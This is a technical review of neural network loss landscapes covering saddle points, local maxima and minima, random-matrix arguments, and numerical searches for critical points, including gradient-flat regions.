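Smooth maxima can appear when the loss is not convex in the last layer's parameters, which can happen when a bounded output activation is combined with squared error. If the output is s = σ(c), where σ is the logistic function, and the target is y, the curvature of the loss in c is σ′² + (s − y)σ″. For an output of 0.1 and a target of 1, this is about −0.057. Cross-entropy with the same output has a curvature of s(1 − s) = 0.09, so the negative curvature comes from combining the logistic function with squared error, not from the logistic function alone.

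Losses with local maxima are easy to construct, although negative curvature in one parameter does not prove that a maximum exists. A network with a single weight a and output tanh(ax) has one when trained on two examples, x = 10 with target −0.5 and x = 1 with target 0.9. The loss has minima near a = −0.04 and a = 1.47, with values of 0.22 and 0.56, and a smooth local maximum of 0.66 between them, at about a = 0.225. Newton's method converges to this maximum from any start close enough. In a network with several inputs and one weight per input, repeating the two examples for each input, with the other inputs set to zero, gives a local maximum in all the weights. With only the original two examples, adding a bias inside the tanh removes the maximum, because the two predictions can then vary independently.

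A loss that is not convex in the outputs can have the same effect even if the output layer is linear. Some losses, such as 1 − exp(−r²/2) for an error r, level off for large errors to limit the influence of outliers. This function curves downward when |r| > 1. If a network can output only a constant c, and half its targets are 3 and half are −3, the loss has a local maximum at c = 0, with a curvature of about −0.09.

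The circle and the torus have maxima because they have no linear output layer. If the circle's radius were also trainable, the model could output any multiple of (cos θ, sin θ). The radius would then act as an output weight, and the maximum would disappear. The only remaining critical points would be global minima, where the output equals the target, and saddles at radius zero, where the direction (cos θ, sin θ) is perpendicular to the target.

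### Saddles as the practical failure

For networks trained with squared error or cross-entropy and a linear output layer, convergence to a maximum is therefore a minor concern, and the main practical problem is convergence to saddles. The output-layer argument guarantees only one direction of positive curvature, so a network with a million parameters and one output bias could still have a saddle with 999,999 directions of negative curvature.

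Even very simple networks have saddles. Cheridito and colleagues classified every critical point for ReLU networks fitted to the line y = x between 0 and 1, and found no maxima. The saddles lie at loss levels of 1/12, 1/972, 1/7500 and so on, and more levels are possible as hidden units are added. In *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks*, Ibragimov, Mukhammadiev and Salimova (2026) classified the critical points for networks whose units cube their input. They also found saddles and poor local minima but no maxima, and showed that every critical point at which no hidden unit responds to the input is a saddle.

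## The argument that saddle points outnumber minima in high dimensions

Maxima are rare in network losses, but this does not settle how saddles compare in number with minima. Dauphin and colleagues argue that in high dimensions saddles outnumber minima exponentially, and that saddles rather than poor minima are therefore the main obstacle to training. Their argument has four premises:

1. At a typical critical point, the Hessian resembles a large random symmetric matrix.
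2. Such a matrix almost never has eigenvalues of one sign only.
3. In random functions of many variables, the index of critical points rises with the value of the function, so high critical points are saddles and minima lie low.
4. Neural network losses behave like these random functions.

The statements about random matrices and random functions are derived by calculation, but the two statements that connect these results to neural networks are analogies, and most of the doubt about the argument concerns those two.

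### Random symmetric matrices

The standard model is the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble. Its matrices are symmetric, with independent normal entries that have mean 0 and variance 1 on the diagonal and ½ elsewhere. For a large n-by-n matrix, a histogram of the eigenvalues approaches Wigner's semicircle,

ρ(λ) = √(2n − λ²) / (πn), for λ between −√(2n) and √(2n).

Half of the eigenvalues are therefore positive on average. If their signs were independent, like coin flips, all n would be positive with probability 2⁻ⁿ. But the eigenvalues of a random matrix are not independent. Their joint probability density is proportional to

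exp(−½ Σ λᵢ²) × Π |λᵢ − λⱼ|,

where the product runs over all pairs. The density falls to zero as any two eigenvalues approach each other, so the eigenvalues repel one another and rarely crowd onto one side of zero.

For n = 2, the probability that both eigenvalues are positive can be calculated exactly with geometry. A matrix with rows (m + d, b) and (b, m − d) has eigenvalues m ± √(d² + b²). In this ensemble m, d and b are independent and have the same variance, so the point (m, d, b) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Both eigenvalues are positive when the point lies inside the cone m > √(d² + b²), which has a half-angle of 45 degrees. The cone covers (1 − cos 45°)/2 = 14.6% of all directions, compared with the 25% expected if each eigenvalue's sign were an independent coin flip.

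Dean and Majumdar, in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, solved the problem for large n by treating the eigenvalues as electric charges that repel each other along a line. Pushing all the charges to one side of zero costs energy for every pair, and the number of pairs grows as n². The probability that all eigenvalues are positive is therefore roughly

exp(−n² ln 3 / 4) = 3^(−n²/4).

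For n = 10, coin flips give a probability of about 1 in 1,000, while this formula gives about 1 in a trillion. The true value is even smaller, because the formula keeps only the leading term. Chiani (2015) calculated exact values in *On the probability that all eigenvalues of Gaussian, Wishart, and double Wishart* and found that multiplying the formula by 10^(−n/6) approximates them closely.

| n | Coin flips, 2⁻ⁿ | Leading term, 3^(−n²/4) | Exact |
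|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.146 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.0010 | 0.00014 |
| 10 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 100 | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹⁹³ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹²¹⁰ |

Rowan tested the claim by generating 100,000 random matrices of size 140, the number of parameters in the regression networks. All had both positive and negative eigenvalues. This was effectively certain in advance, since Chiani's corrected formula puts the probability that all eigenvalues share a sign near 10⁻²³⁶¹. Even if each sign were an independent coin flip, the probability would be about 10⁻⁴². Bhargava, Cremona and colleagues (2015), in *What is the probability that a random integral quadratic form*, calculated exact probabilities for small matrices. By their figures, 100,000 draws at size 6 would produce about one matrix whose eigenvalues all share a sign. They also tried entries drawn uniformly from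 an interval. At size 4, 98.2% of those matrices had eigenvalues of both signs, compared with 99.5% for normal entries, so the effect does not depend on the normal distribution.

The same probability applies to random polynomials. A quadratic usually has one critical point, which is a minimum only if every eigenvalue of its Hessian is positive. *On the number of minima of a random polynomial* extends this argument to higher degrees and concludes that most random polynomials "of reasonable degree have only saddle points".

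### Random functions

In *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, Bray and Dean (2006) started from a random function of n variables rather than a random matrix, so the Hessians they studied came from an actual function. The function's values are normally distributed, and the correlation between its values at two points depends only on the distance between them. They calculated the average number of critical points at each index and each value of the function.

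The Hessian of such a function differs from the standard random matrix only in that all its diagonal entries share a random part. This adds the same random number to every eigenvalue, which shifts the semicircle without changing its shape. The probability that the semicircle deforms enough to make all eigenvalues positive falls exponentially in n², but the probability of a shift large enough to do the same falls only exponentially in n. Bray and Dean point out that the n² law therefore does not hold at the critical points of random functions.

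Let u be the shift to the right as a fraction of the semicircle's half-width. The index is the part of the semicircle that remains below zero,

(arccos u − u√(1 − u²)) / π.

In Bray and Dean's formulas, critical points with shift u are, to leading order, exp(−nu²) times as common as those with no shift. The function's typical value at these points falls in proportion to u. In the table, 0 is the function's average value and −1 is the value at which minima are most common.

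| Shift u | Index | Typical value | Relative number for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 (maxima) | 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| −0.5 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.5 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.75 | 0.07 | −0.75 | 4 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| 1 | 0 (minima) | −1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

The ratio of minima to the most common saddles is thus about e⁻ⁿ. For n = 10 this is about 5 in 100,000, which is lower than the coin-flip estimate but about two billion times the exact random-matrix value. Dean and Majumdar (2008), in *Extreme Value Statistics of Eigenvalues of Gaussian Random Matrices*, also note that minima are much more likely in the random-function setting. Rowan's model of independent entries therefore greatly exaggerates the rarity of minima, even for random functions.

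*Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields* (2025) describes the bottom of such landscapes in more detail. If the domain is large enough, the lowest critical points are all minima. Above a certain level, saddles with one direction of negative curvature also appear, then saddles with two, and so on.

Minima can be numerous even when saddle points outnumber them. Fyodorov and Williams, in *Replica Symmetry Breaking Condition Exposed by Random Matrix Calculation of Landscape Complexity*, added a smooth bowl to the random function, much as weight decay adds one to a network's loss. A steep bowl suppresses most critical points. Once the bowl is shallow enough for the number of critical points to grow exponentially with n, the number of minima also grows exponentially, though more slowly. When the bowl is only slightly shallower than this threshold, the saddles that remain numerous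 have an index close to zero.

Dauphin and colleagues also infer that all local minima are likely to be close to the global minimum in loss, but this does not follow in general. The lowest value of a random function keeps falling as its domain grows, while in Bray and Dean's formulas the value at which minima are most common stays the same. Most minima in a large domain can therefore lie well above the global one.

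### How far network losses resemble random functions

Network Hessians have structure that random ones lack. With squared error, the Hessian is the sum of two parts:

H = Gauss-Newton matrix + (1/N) Σ eₖ∇²fₖ,

where eₖ is the error on example k and ∇²fₖ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. Because the first part has no negative eigenvalues, all negative curvature comes from the second part, which shrinks to zero with the errors. This gives a reason for low-loss critical points to have a low index, and it doesn't require the loss to be random.

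Network structure also rules out some of what the random model predicts. With piecewise linear activations and a convex loss, the trace of the Hessian is nonnegative, and so is the average eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues follow a semicircle distribution, at most half of them can then be negative. The upper part of Bray and Dean's curve, where the index rises from ½ to 1, therefore has no counterpart in these networks unless their spectra are far from semicircular.

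The spectra are far from semicircular. Rowan found that most of the 140 eigenvalues were close to zero where Newton's method stopped, whereas a semicircle centered on zero would have only about two of them (1.3%) within a hundredth of its half-width from zero. Dauphin and colleagues acknowledge that their network spectra are not exactly semicircular and have a large peak at zero. If only a few directions have appreciable curvature, the chance that all of them curve upward depends on the number of those directions, not on the total number of parameters, and eigenvalues that are exactly zero do not determine the type of the critical point.

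Rowan concedes that a purely random Hessian of size 140 would practically rule out minima, even though the loss should have one somewhere because squared error cannot fall below zero.

In 2015, Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive the resemblance by reducing the loss of a ReLU network to the energy of a spin glass, a physical model of disordered magnets. The reduction needs seven assumptions. In *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, Kawaguchi observes that the resulting loss depends on neither the targets nor the activation function, so its critical points are the same whatever the network has to learn. Kawaguchi keeps parts of only two assumptions, namely that each path through the network is switched on with the same probability, independently of the input and the weights. Averaging over these random switches makes the network linear. A real ReLU unit switches on or off according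 to its input, so Kawaguchi's proof does not cover real ReLU networks.

Even in physics, theory and simulation don't match exactly. Bray and Dean predict that the index of low-lying saddles rises as the 3/2 power of the energy above a threshold, but in most simulations of glass-forming liquids the relationship is linear. Bray and Dean suggest that the landscapes may differ, or that the simulations sample critical points unevenly because they start from equilibrium. Searches for critical points of network losses carry a similar risk of bias, which matters for the numerical tests of the link between loss and index.

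### Bad local minima exist

The random-function argument makes poor local minima rare but doesn't rule them out, and for many networks it is easy to prove that they exist. Cheridito and colleagues found a dead-unit minimum for the line y = x, and a similar one exists in every ReLU network that has hidden biases and an output bias and is trained with squared error. If the biases in the last hidden layer are sufficiently negative, every unit in that layer is dead. If the output bias then equals the mean of the targets, the network is at a local minimum with a loss of half the variance of the targets, regardless of its width or depth.

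These minima fill a region of parameter space with one dimension fewer than the whole space, so there are infinitely many of them and they can't be compared with saddles by counting. Training a wide network from a random start still rarely reaches them, because every unit in a layer would have to be dead at once.

Poor minima can occur without dead units. The one-weight tanh network with two training examples, described earlier, has a local minimum with more than twice the loss of the global one. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites 2018 work by Safran and Shamir on such minima in shallow ReLU networks. *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2021) reports earlier work showing that a linear network can also have a poor local minimum if neither the layer widths nor the data are restricted.

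### Exact results for linear networks

Linear networks also support the claim that saddle points are prevalent, and this evidence does not depend on random matrices. A linear network multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices. Its loss is not convex, because the weights multiply each other, but under mild conditions on the data it has no poor minima.

Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that every local minimum of the squared error is global for linear networks with one hidden layer. Their proof assumed, among other things, that the hidden layer was narrower than the input and output layers. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* extends the result to linear networks with any depth and layer widths, and shows that every other critical point is a saddle. It assumes that the data matrices have full rank and that a matrix built from the inputs and targets has distinct eigenvalues.

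With one hidden layer, the saddles can be counted by type. The best linear prediction of the targets has a set of principal directions. At a critical point, the network fits some of these directions exactly and the rest not at all, and it can fit at most as many as it has hidden units. With ten outputs and five hidden units, there are 638 possible selections of directions. Selecting the five strongest gives the global minima, and the other 637 selections give saddles.

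Networks with one hidden layer have only strict saddles, but deeper networks also have saddles with no negative curvature. The smallest example has three weights and the loss ½(abc − 1)². At a = b = c = 0 every second derivative is zero, and only the third-order term −abc can lower the loss nearby. If a ≠ 0 and b = c = 0, the Hessian has eigenvalues |a|, −|a| and 0, so the saddle is strict.

Exact Newton steps lead to the degenerate saddle. Wherever the Hessian of this loss is invertible, the Newton step multiplies all three weights by the same factor,

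(1 − 4p) / (2 − 5p), where p = abc.

Near the origin, each Newton step roughly halves the weights, as on the monkey saddle. From a = b = c = 0.5, the first two steps shrink the weights to 0.18 and then 0.09. Gradient descent with a small step size increases all three weights from the same start, toward the minimum at 1.

Achour and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for a saddle of a deep linear network to be strict, based on the ranks of products of the weight matrices. They also show that non-strict saddles occur at only r loss values, where r is the width of the thinnest layer. In the three-weight network the only such value is ½. Each value is the lowest loss that a linear map of some restricted rank can reach, so a network near such a saddle has learned part of the task and then stopped improving.

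Achour and colleagues tested the practical difference on a linear network of depth five, trained with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. They started each run near a saddle, at a distance of about 10% of the saddle's norm. Adam left strict saddles quickly but often needed many passes through the data to leave non-strict ones. On the training curve alone, those plateaus would have looked the same as a global minimum.

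### Saddles from symmetry and neuron splitting

Symmetry between hidden units creates saddles in nonlinear networks, without any assumption of randomness or linearity. Swapping two hidden units, together with their weights, leaves the loss unchanged. When the two units are identical, their gradients are therefore equal and cannot separate them. *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (2025) uses this principle to explain why a minimum of a smaller network becomes a critical point of a larger one.

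Fukumizu and Amari found an explicit way to construct critical points of a wider network from those of a narrower one, which *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) restates for networks with one hidden layer. The construction starts at a critical point of the narrow network and replaces a hidden unit, which has incoming weights w and output weight a, with two copies that keep the incoming weights w and have output weights γa and (1 − γ)a. The network's output is the same for every γ. The gradient for each copy's output weight equals the original unit's, and the gradient for its incoming weights is the original's multiplied by γ or 1 − γ. These gradients are all zero because the original unit's are, so each critical point of the narrow network produces a line of critical points in the wider one, all with the same loss.

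Second derivatives show which points on the line are saddles. Moving the copies apart by a vector v, while keeping their weighted average at w, changes the loss by approximately

½γ(1 − γ)vᵀBv,

where B is the average over the examples of the error times a times the second-derivative matrix of the unit's activation with respect to w. If B has eigenvalues of both signs, every point on the line is a saddle, except possibly at γ = 0 and γ = 1. If all of B's eigenvalues have the same sign and the narrow network was at a strict minimum, the type depends on γ. Either the stretch between 0 and 1 consists of local minima and the rest of the line of saddles, or the reverse.

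Splitting can therefore turn a minimum into saddles, but Ding and colleagues prove that splitting a unit at a saddle of the narrow network always gives saddles in the wide one. *Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory* (2025) derives a similar hierarchy for networks that store patterns, in which wide networks contain the critical points of narrower ones, and these points tend to be saddles.

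*Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* notes that the number of saddle lines grows factorially with the width of the network. This growth alone overstates how far saddles outnumber minima, because reordering the units multiplies the minima too. A minimum with ten distinct hidden units has 10! copies, about 3.6 million. Splitting one unit of a critical point with nine distinct units gives 9 × 10!/2 lines, about 16 million, which is only 4.5 times as many. Splitting units in still narrower networks adds more lines.

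These saddles also differ from those in the random-function argument. The construction does not require them to have a large index, since a single direction of negative curvature is enough to make a critical point a saddle. Because they form lines, their Hessians have at least one zero eigenvalue, so the guarantee that Newton's method converges quadratically does not cover them. A lightly damped Newton step can still move toward them.

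### Two ReLU neurons

Li and colleagues worked out nearly the whole loss landscape of one small nonlinear network, which has two ReLU units with trainable incoming weights and output weights fixed at 1. It is trained to match the output of a "teacher" network of the same form, whose two weight vectors have length 1 and meet at an angle of at most 90 degrees. The loss is averaged over normally distributed inputs, not over a finite training set.

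When a two-unit network is trained to match a two-unit teacher, every critical point at which both trained weight vectors are nonzero is provably either a global minimum or a strict saddle. Most of the saddles have both vectors on the line that bisects the angle between the teacher's two vectors. In one family of saddles, both vectors point in the direction of the bisector and only the sum of their lengths is fixed. Splitting the unit of a single-unit network in two produces this family. When the teacher's vectors are at right angles, the sum is about 1.51 and the loss is about 0.09, compared with 0.66 for a network that outputs zero.

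Training normally leads toward the saddles. From small random weights, both vectors first turn toward the bisector, because the average of the teacher's two directions gives the strongest signal. Gradient descent with very small steps then comes close to the saddle before the vectors separate and each aligns with one of the teacher's directions. Li and colleagues prove that, for a particular kind of starting point, the escape time grows only logarithmically with the input dimension.

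## Numerical searches for critical points of network losses

Complete lists of critical points exist only for linear networks and a few tiny nonlinear ones. For other networks, researchers search numerically for points where the gradient is zero. These searches can stop at points that are not critical and can find some kinds of critical point more easily than others. Both problems affect the best-known measurement of how saddles are distributed in network losses.

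### Two surveys of XOR

In the XOR problem, a network must give one output when its two inputs are equal and another when they differ. In *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem* (1996), Coetzee and Stonick tried to find every critical point of the loss for a network with two tanh hidden units and a tanh output. The loss was the squared error plus a weight-decay term.

They used a homotopy, a method that gradually deforms an easy problem into a hard one. From starting weights θ₀, they followed the solutions of

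(1 − t)(θ − θ₀) + t·g(θ) = 0

as t changed. At t = 0 the only solution is θ₀. At t = 1 the first term vanishes, so every solution is a critical point. The algorithm changes t in small steps and corrects θ after each one. A path can double back and cross t = 1 several times, and each crossing gives another critical point. Because many paths run off to infinity after a few crossings, Coetzee and Stonick added a second homotopy that moves between disconnected paths.

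They accepted a point only if the absolute values of its gradient components added up to less than 10⁻¹⁰. For comparison, they ran a damped Newton method and a conjugate gradient descent method, which finds only minima. They repeated the search on a harder task called Yin-Yang, in which a network with five hidden units separates 45 points in the plane into two classes. In the table, solutions that differ only in the order of the hidden units or the signs of their weights count as one.

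| Method | XOR minima | XOR saddles | Yin-Yang minima | Yin-Yang saddles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | 17 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Damped Newton | 6 | 38 | 0 | 10 |
| One-stage homotopy | 16 | 12 | 15 | 63 |
| Two-stage homotopy | 17 | 44 | 12 | 1,621 |
| All methods, without duplicates | 17 | 44 | 28 | 1,694 |

None of the searches found a maximum. Each XOR solution has up to eight copies, because the two hidden units can swap places and each can change sign, so the 61 solutions represent up to 488 critical points. XOR has 2.6 saddles for every minimum. Yin-Yang has at least 60, but the exact ratio is unknown because Coetzee and Stonick stopped the two-stage search after several weeks, while it was still finding new solutions.

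The damped Newton results are direct evidence that the method is attracted to saddles. On XOR, it found 38 of the 44 saddles but only 6 of the 17 minima. On Yin-Yang, 100 starts led to ten saddles and no minima, although the method often failed to converge.

A saddle is not necessarily a poor solution. On Yin-Yang, three saddles and two minima classify every point correctly. On XOR, four minima do, but no saddles do.

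Minima are also far more common here than in the random-function model, where the ratio of minima to the most common saddles is about e⁻ⁿ in n dimensions. With the Yin-Yang network's roughly 20 weights, the model would predict one minimum for about every 500 million such saddles. Weight decay removes critical points and may explain part of the difference.

Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, returned to XOR with methods that chemists use to map the energy of molecules. Their networks had one to six tanh hidden units, a cross-entropy loss and weight decay on every parameter. They moved between minima by randomly changing the weights, then looked for saddles with exactly one negative Hessian eigenvalue on paths between pairs of minima.

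The numbers of minima and saddles grew rapidly as Mehta and colleagues added hidden units, and the number of saddles per minimum also increased. Stronger weight decay had the opposite effect. With six hidden units and a decay coefficient of 0.01, only two minima remained besides the one with all weights at zero.

The all-zero network is a poor local minimum at every setting tested. On XOR, its errors are uncorrelated with either input, so small weight changes cannot lower the cross-entropy to second order, and weight decay penalizes those changes.

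Mehta and colleagues searched systematically only for saddles with one negative eigenvalue, so their survey does not give the total number of saddles. They did identify one other kind. Two hidden units are enough to solve XOR, but in a network with N hidden units, the solution that uses only two of them is a saddle with N − 2 negative eigenvalues. For N = 6, 4 of the 32 eigenvalues are negative, which gives an index of 0.125.

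### The 2014 measurement of loss and index

Dauphin and colleagues tested whether the index of critical points rises with the loss in neural networks, as it does in random functions. They trained small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (color photographs of ten kinds of object), with the images reduced to 10 by 10 pixels. They used Newton's method to find critical points because it is attracted to those of any index.

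The MNIST searches used 20 training runs with the saddle-free Newton method. One hundred searches started from the parameters of a randomly chosen run after 0 to 20 passes through the data, with a little random noise added. Another hundred started from random weights. For CIFAR-10, Dauphin and colleagues trained 100 tanh networks by stochastic gradient descent for between 10 and 300 passes, then ran Newton's method from points reached during training.

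Dauphin and colleagues plotted the index of the critical points against their loss. The points lay close to a rising curve, with few directions of negative curvature at low loss and many at high loss. The distribution of eigenvalues also shifted toward negative values as the loss rose. Dauphin and colleagues concluded that the random-function prediction holds qualitatively for neural networks.

Pennington and Bahri (2017), in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, calculated that the number of negative eigenvalues at critical points of small index grows as the 3/2 power of the loss, and their simulations matched this prediction.

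These conclusions depend on whether the searches ended at critical points. Dauphin and colleagues do not report how small the gradient had to be before they accepted a point as critical.

### A test on a linear network

In *Numerically Recovering the Critical Points of a Deep Linear Autoencoder*, Frye, Wadia and colleagues (2019) tested the search methods on a network whose critical points are known exactly. The network was a linear autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input, and had 16 inputs, 4 hidden units and 16 outputs. Each critical point corresponds to a selection of at most four of the data's 16 principal directions, which gives one minimum and 2,516 saddles.

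One comparison covered three methods, with 150 runs each. Gradient descent on ½‖g‖², half the squared length of the gradient, stalled before reaching a critical point in 62.7% of runs. A damped Newton method and a variant called Newton-MR did much better. Newton-MR was the fastest, with a median of 221 iterations compared with 430 for damped Newton.

The points found by the searches matched the true losses and indices only when their squared gradient norm was below 10⁻¹⁰. Pennington and Bahri had used a cutoff of 10⁻⁶, which Frye and colleagues found too loose, especially at low losses. Frye and colleagues also plotted index against loss for the starting points of the searches. The plot had the same rising shape reported in 2014 and 2017, even though these were ordinary points on training paths and not critical points.

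The methods also sampled the critical points unevenly, favoring low-loss saddles at which the network had learned the strongest directions. Frye and colleagues measured how evenly the searches covered the 16 directions using the entropy of the distribution, which is 4 bits if all are equally common. The entropy was 3.05 bits when the starting points were spaced evenly by loss, as in the 2017 study, and 2.22 bits when they were spaced evenly over training time, as in the 2014 study. Adding noise to the latter starting points, as Dauphin and colleagues had done, raised the entropy to 2.50 bits.

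### Gradient-flat points

Success on a linear network did not extend to nonlinear ones. In *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, Frye, Wadia and colleagues (2020) ran Newton-MR on an autoencoder that used the same data but had smooth nonlinear activations. None of the runs showed the sudden acceleration typical of Newton's method near a nondegenerate critical point, and the final gradients were many orders of magnitude larger than for the linear network. The researchers attributed much of the failure to gradient-flat points.

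At a gradient-flat point, Hg = 0, so the gradient lies entirely in directions of zero curvature. Every critical point is gradient-flat because g = 0 there. At a strict gradient-flat point, the gradient is nonzero, so the loss can still decrease, but it is linear along the gradient up to second order.

Newton-MR stalls at such points because the step it computes there is zero. *Critical Point Finding with Newton-MR by Analogy to Computing Square Roots* (Frye, 2019) derives the method from two minimizations. The first finds the step s that minimizes ‖Hs + g‖, since Hs = −g may have no exact solution. The second is a line search that scales the step to reduce the gradient norm at the new point. If Hg = 0, no step can make ‖Hs + g‖ smaller than ‖g‖, and the shortest step that achieves this value is s = 0. Gradient descent on ½‖g‖² stops at the same points because the gradient of that function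 is Hg.

Frye and colleagues illustrate this with the function

f(x, y) = ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x + 0.9y⁴ + 5y² + 40.

The function's slope along x is x³ − 6x + 9, which factors into (x + 3)(x² − 3x + 3). The second factor is always positive, so this slope is zero only at x = −3. The slope along y is zero only at y = 0. The only critical point is therefore (−3, 0), where the curvatures are 21 and 10 and the function has its minimum value of 6.25.

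The curvature along x is 3x² − 6, which is zero at x = ±√2. At (√2, 0), the gradient is (9 − 4√2, 0), or about (3.34, 0), and the Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 along x and 10 along y. The gradient lies along x, so this is a strict gradient-flat point. The function's value there is about 47.7, far above the minimum.

The length of the gradient has a local minimum at (√2, 0). A search that moves from there to (−3, 0) in small steps has to pass x = −√2, where the slope rises to about 14.7. A method that accepts only steps that shorten the gradient can therefore cross this region only with a step long enough to jump over it.

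Exact Newton steps without a line search behave erratically near the flat point. At (0, 0), the curvature along x is −6, so the first step goes uphill to x = 1.5, and the second happens to land exactly on the minimum. From (2, 0), x goes to 1.17, 3.04, 2.17 and then 1.41, where the curvature is so close to zero that the next step sends x to about 73.

Newton-MR's line search prevents such jumps, but some of its runs converge to (√2, 0), where the squared length of the gradient settles near 11 instead of zero. On a plot with a linear scale, this can look like convergence to zero because the starting value is often hundreds of times larger.

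Gradient descent does not have this difficulty because the function rises with x everywhere to the right of −3, so small gradient steps lead to the minimum from any starting point. Newton-type methods can therefore fail at gradient-flat points, separately from their attraction to saddles and maxima.

### One hundred runs on a small autoencoder

To find out how common gradient-flat points are in network losses, Frye and colleagues trained an autoencoder with about 550 parameters and hidden layers of 8 and 16 units on 10,000 MNIST images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels. They ran Newton-MR 100 times from points along the training paths, for 500 iterations each.

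In practice a computed gradient never lies exactly in directions of zero curvature, so they measured flatness by the relative error of the Newton step,

r = ‖Hs + g‖ / (‖H‖‖s‖ + ‖g‖),

where ‖H‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of H. The value of r is 0 when the step solves the Newton equation exactly and 1 when no part of the gradient can be removed. They counted a point as gradient-flat if r was above 0.9.

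| Where the run ended | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Likely critical point (squared gradient length below 10⁻¹⁰) | 14% |
| Gradient-flat region | 28% |
| Neither | 58% |

Most runs encountered flat regions, even if they did not end in one. In 89 of the 100 runs, r rose above 0.9 at some point, and in 50 it rose above 0.99. One run settled in a flat region with a squared gradient length of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is smaller than any value during training. A search with a loose cutoff would have accepted that point as critical.

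Frye and colleagues then plotted index against loss at the flattest point of each run, keeping only points with a squared gradient norm below 10⁻⁴. The plot showed the same rising curve as the earlier studies, with no near-minima at high losses, although most of the points were not critical. The likely critical points did not follow the curve. They had a low index but the same loss as a network with all its parameters at zero, which ignores its input.

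The form of the Hessian is one possible explanation for the curve. With squared error, all the negative curvature comes from a part of the Hessian that shrinks as the errors shrink, whether or not the gradient is zero. Noncritical points on a training path can therefore produce a rising curve, so finding one does not show that the points are critical.

Two further experiments gave similar results. On a digit classifier, about 90% of 60 runs encountered a gradient-flat region, though fewer ended in one. On a network of 1,160 parameters that memorized random labels for 50 images, 31 of 50 runs did so.

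The memorizing network also had a poor local minimum with a loss of ln 2, the loss of a classifier that always gives both classes a probability of ½. The all-zero network has this loss, and it is a local minimum because, with three layers of weights and no biases, the cross-entropy changes only with the cube of small weights, while weight decay grows with their square.

The case against the 2014 measurement is strong but indirect. Frye and colleagues could not repeat the original experiment because the 2014 paper leaves out too many details, but a damped Newton method like the one it used performed poorly in their own tests. They also note that in one of the 2014 training experiments, the saddle-free Newton method seems to have stopped with a gradient length of about 1, only ten times smaller than during training. If the searches for critical points stopped at similar values, most of the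 plotted points were probably not critical. Frye and colleagues allow that some of their own low-gradient points may lie near real critical points, in which case the simple curve would be incomplete rather than an artifact.

### Where ordinary training stops

*Are Saddles Good Enough for Deep Learning?* (Sankar and Balasubramanian, 2017) examined the points at which ordinary training ends. Sankar and Balasubramanian trained ReLU networks with 25 hidden units on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, using features from a larger network as the CIFAR-10 inputs. They stopped training when the error barely changed from one pass through the data to the next, and then computed all the eigenvalues of the Hessian.

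| Data and method | Positive | Negative | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, momentum | 15,877 | 2,383 | 1,620 |
| MNIST, Adam | 15,958 | 2,274 | 1,625 |
| MNIST, Adagrad | 15,136 | 3,123 | 1,625 |
| CIFAR-10, momentum | 6,063 | 410 | 208 |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | 4,701 | 1,515 | 376 |
| CIFAR-10, Adagrad | 6,242 | 272 | 170 |

Because the Hessian has positive, negative and many zero eigenvalues, Sankar and Balasubramanian concluded that deep networks converge to degenerate saddles. Gradient descent with added noise, which is meant to escape saddles, ended at similar points. The networks still classified about 95% of the images correctly, so the paper calls these points "good saddles".

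The eigenvalues do not establish that the endpoints are saddles, because a saddle must have zero gradient and Sankar and Balasubramanian report no gradient lengths. The error could also almost stop changing at a gradient-flat point or on a gentle slope. Computing ‖g‖ and ‖Hg‖ would help distinguish these cases. Both are close to zero at a critical point, only ‖Hg‖ is at a strict gradient-flat point, and neither is on an ordinary slope.

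The thousands of negative eigenvalues are evidence against convergence to a saddle, because any such saddle would be strict. Lee and colleagues proved that, for smooth losses, gradient descent with a small enough step size almost never converges to a strict saddle from a random start. The theorem does not formally apply to ReLU networks or to the methods in the table, but it makes stopping early, at a point with a nonzero gradient, the more likely explanation.

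Many pixels at the edge of MNIST images are always black, which may explain the number of zero eigenvalues. The weights attached to such a pixel have no effect on the loss, so with 25 hidden units, 65 of these pixels would produce exactly 1,625 zero eigenvalues. These would be present at every setting of the parameters and so would not be evidence of where training ends.

Mehta and colleagues contrast their XOR results with this conclusion because their two-unit solution is a saddle with no zero eigenvalues. But the setups differ too much for a direct comparison. Mehta and colleagues applied weight decay to every parameter specifically to avoid zero eigenvalues.

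### Searches in 2025 and 2026

The evidence for saddles in tiny networks does not have these weaknesses. Coetzee and Stonick used a strict cutoff, and weight decay kept the Hessians at their solutions invertible. In linear networks, saddles have been proved to exist, and the searches find them. Near-singular Hessians are also well established. In the 2020 autoencoder experiments, Newton-MR could solve the Newton equation accurately on fewer than 5% of its steps. It remains unproved that index rises with loss at the true critical points of larger nonlinear networks, because no search has produced a reliable sample of those points.

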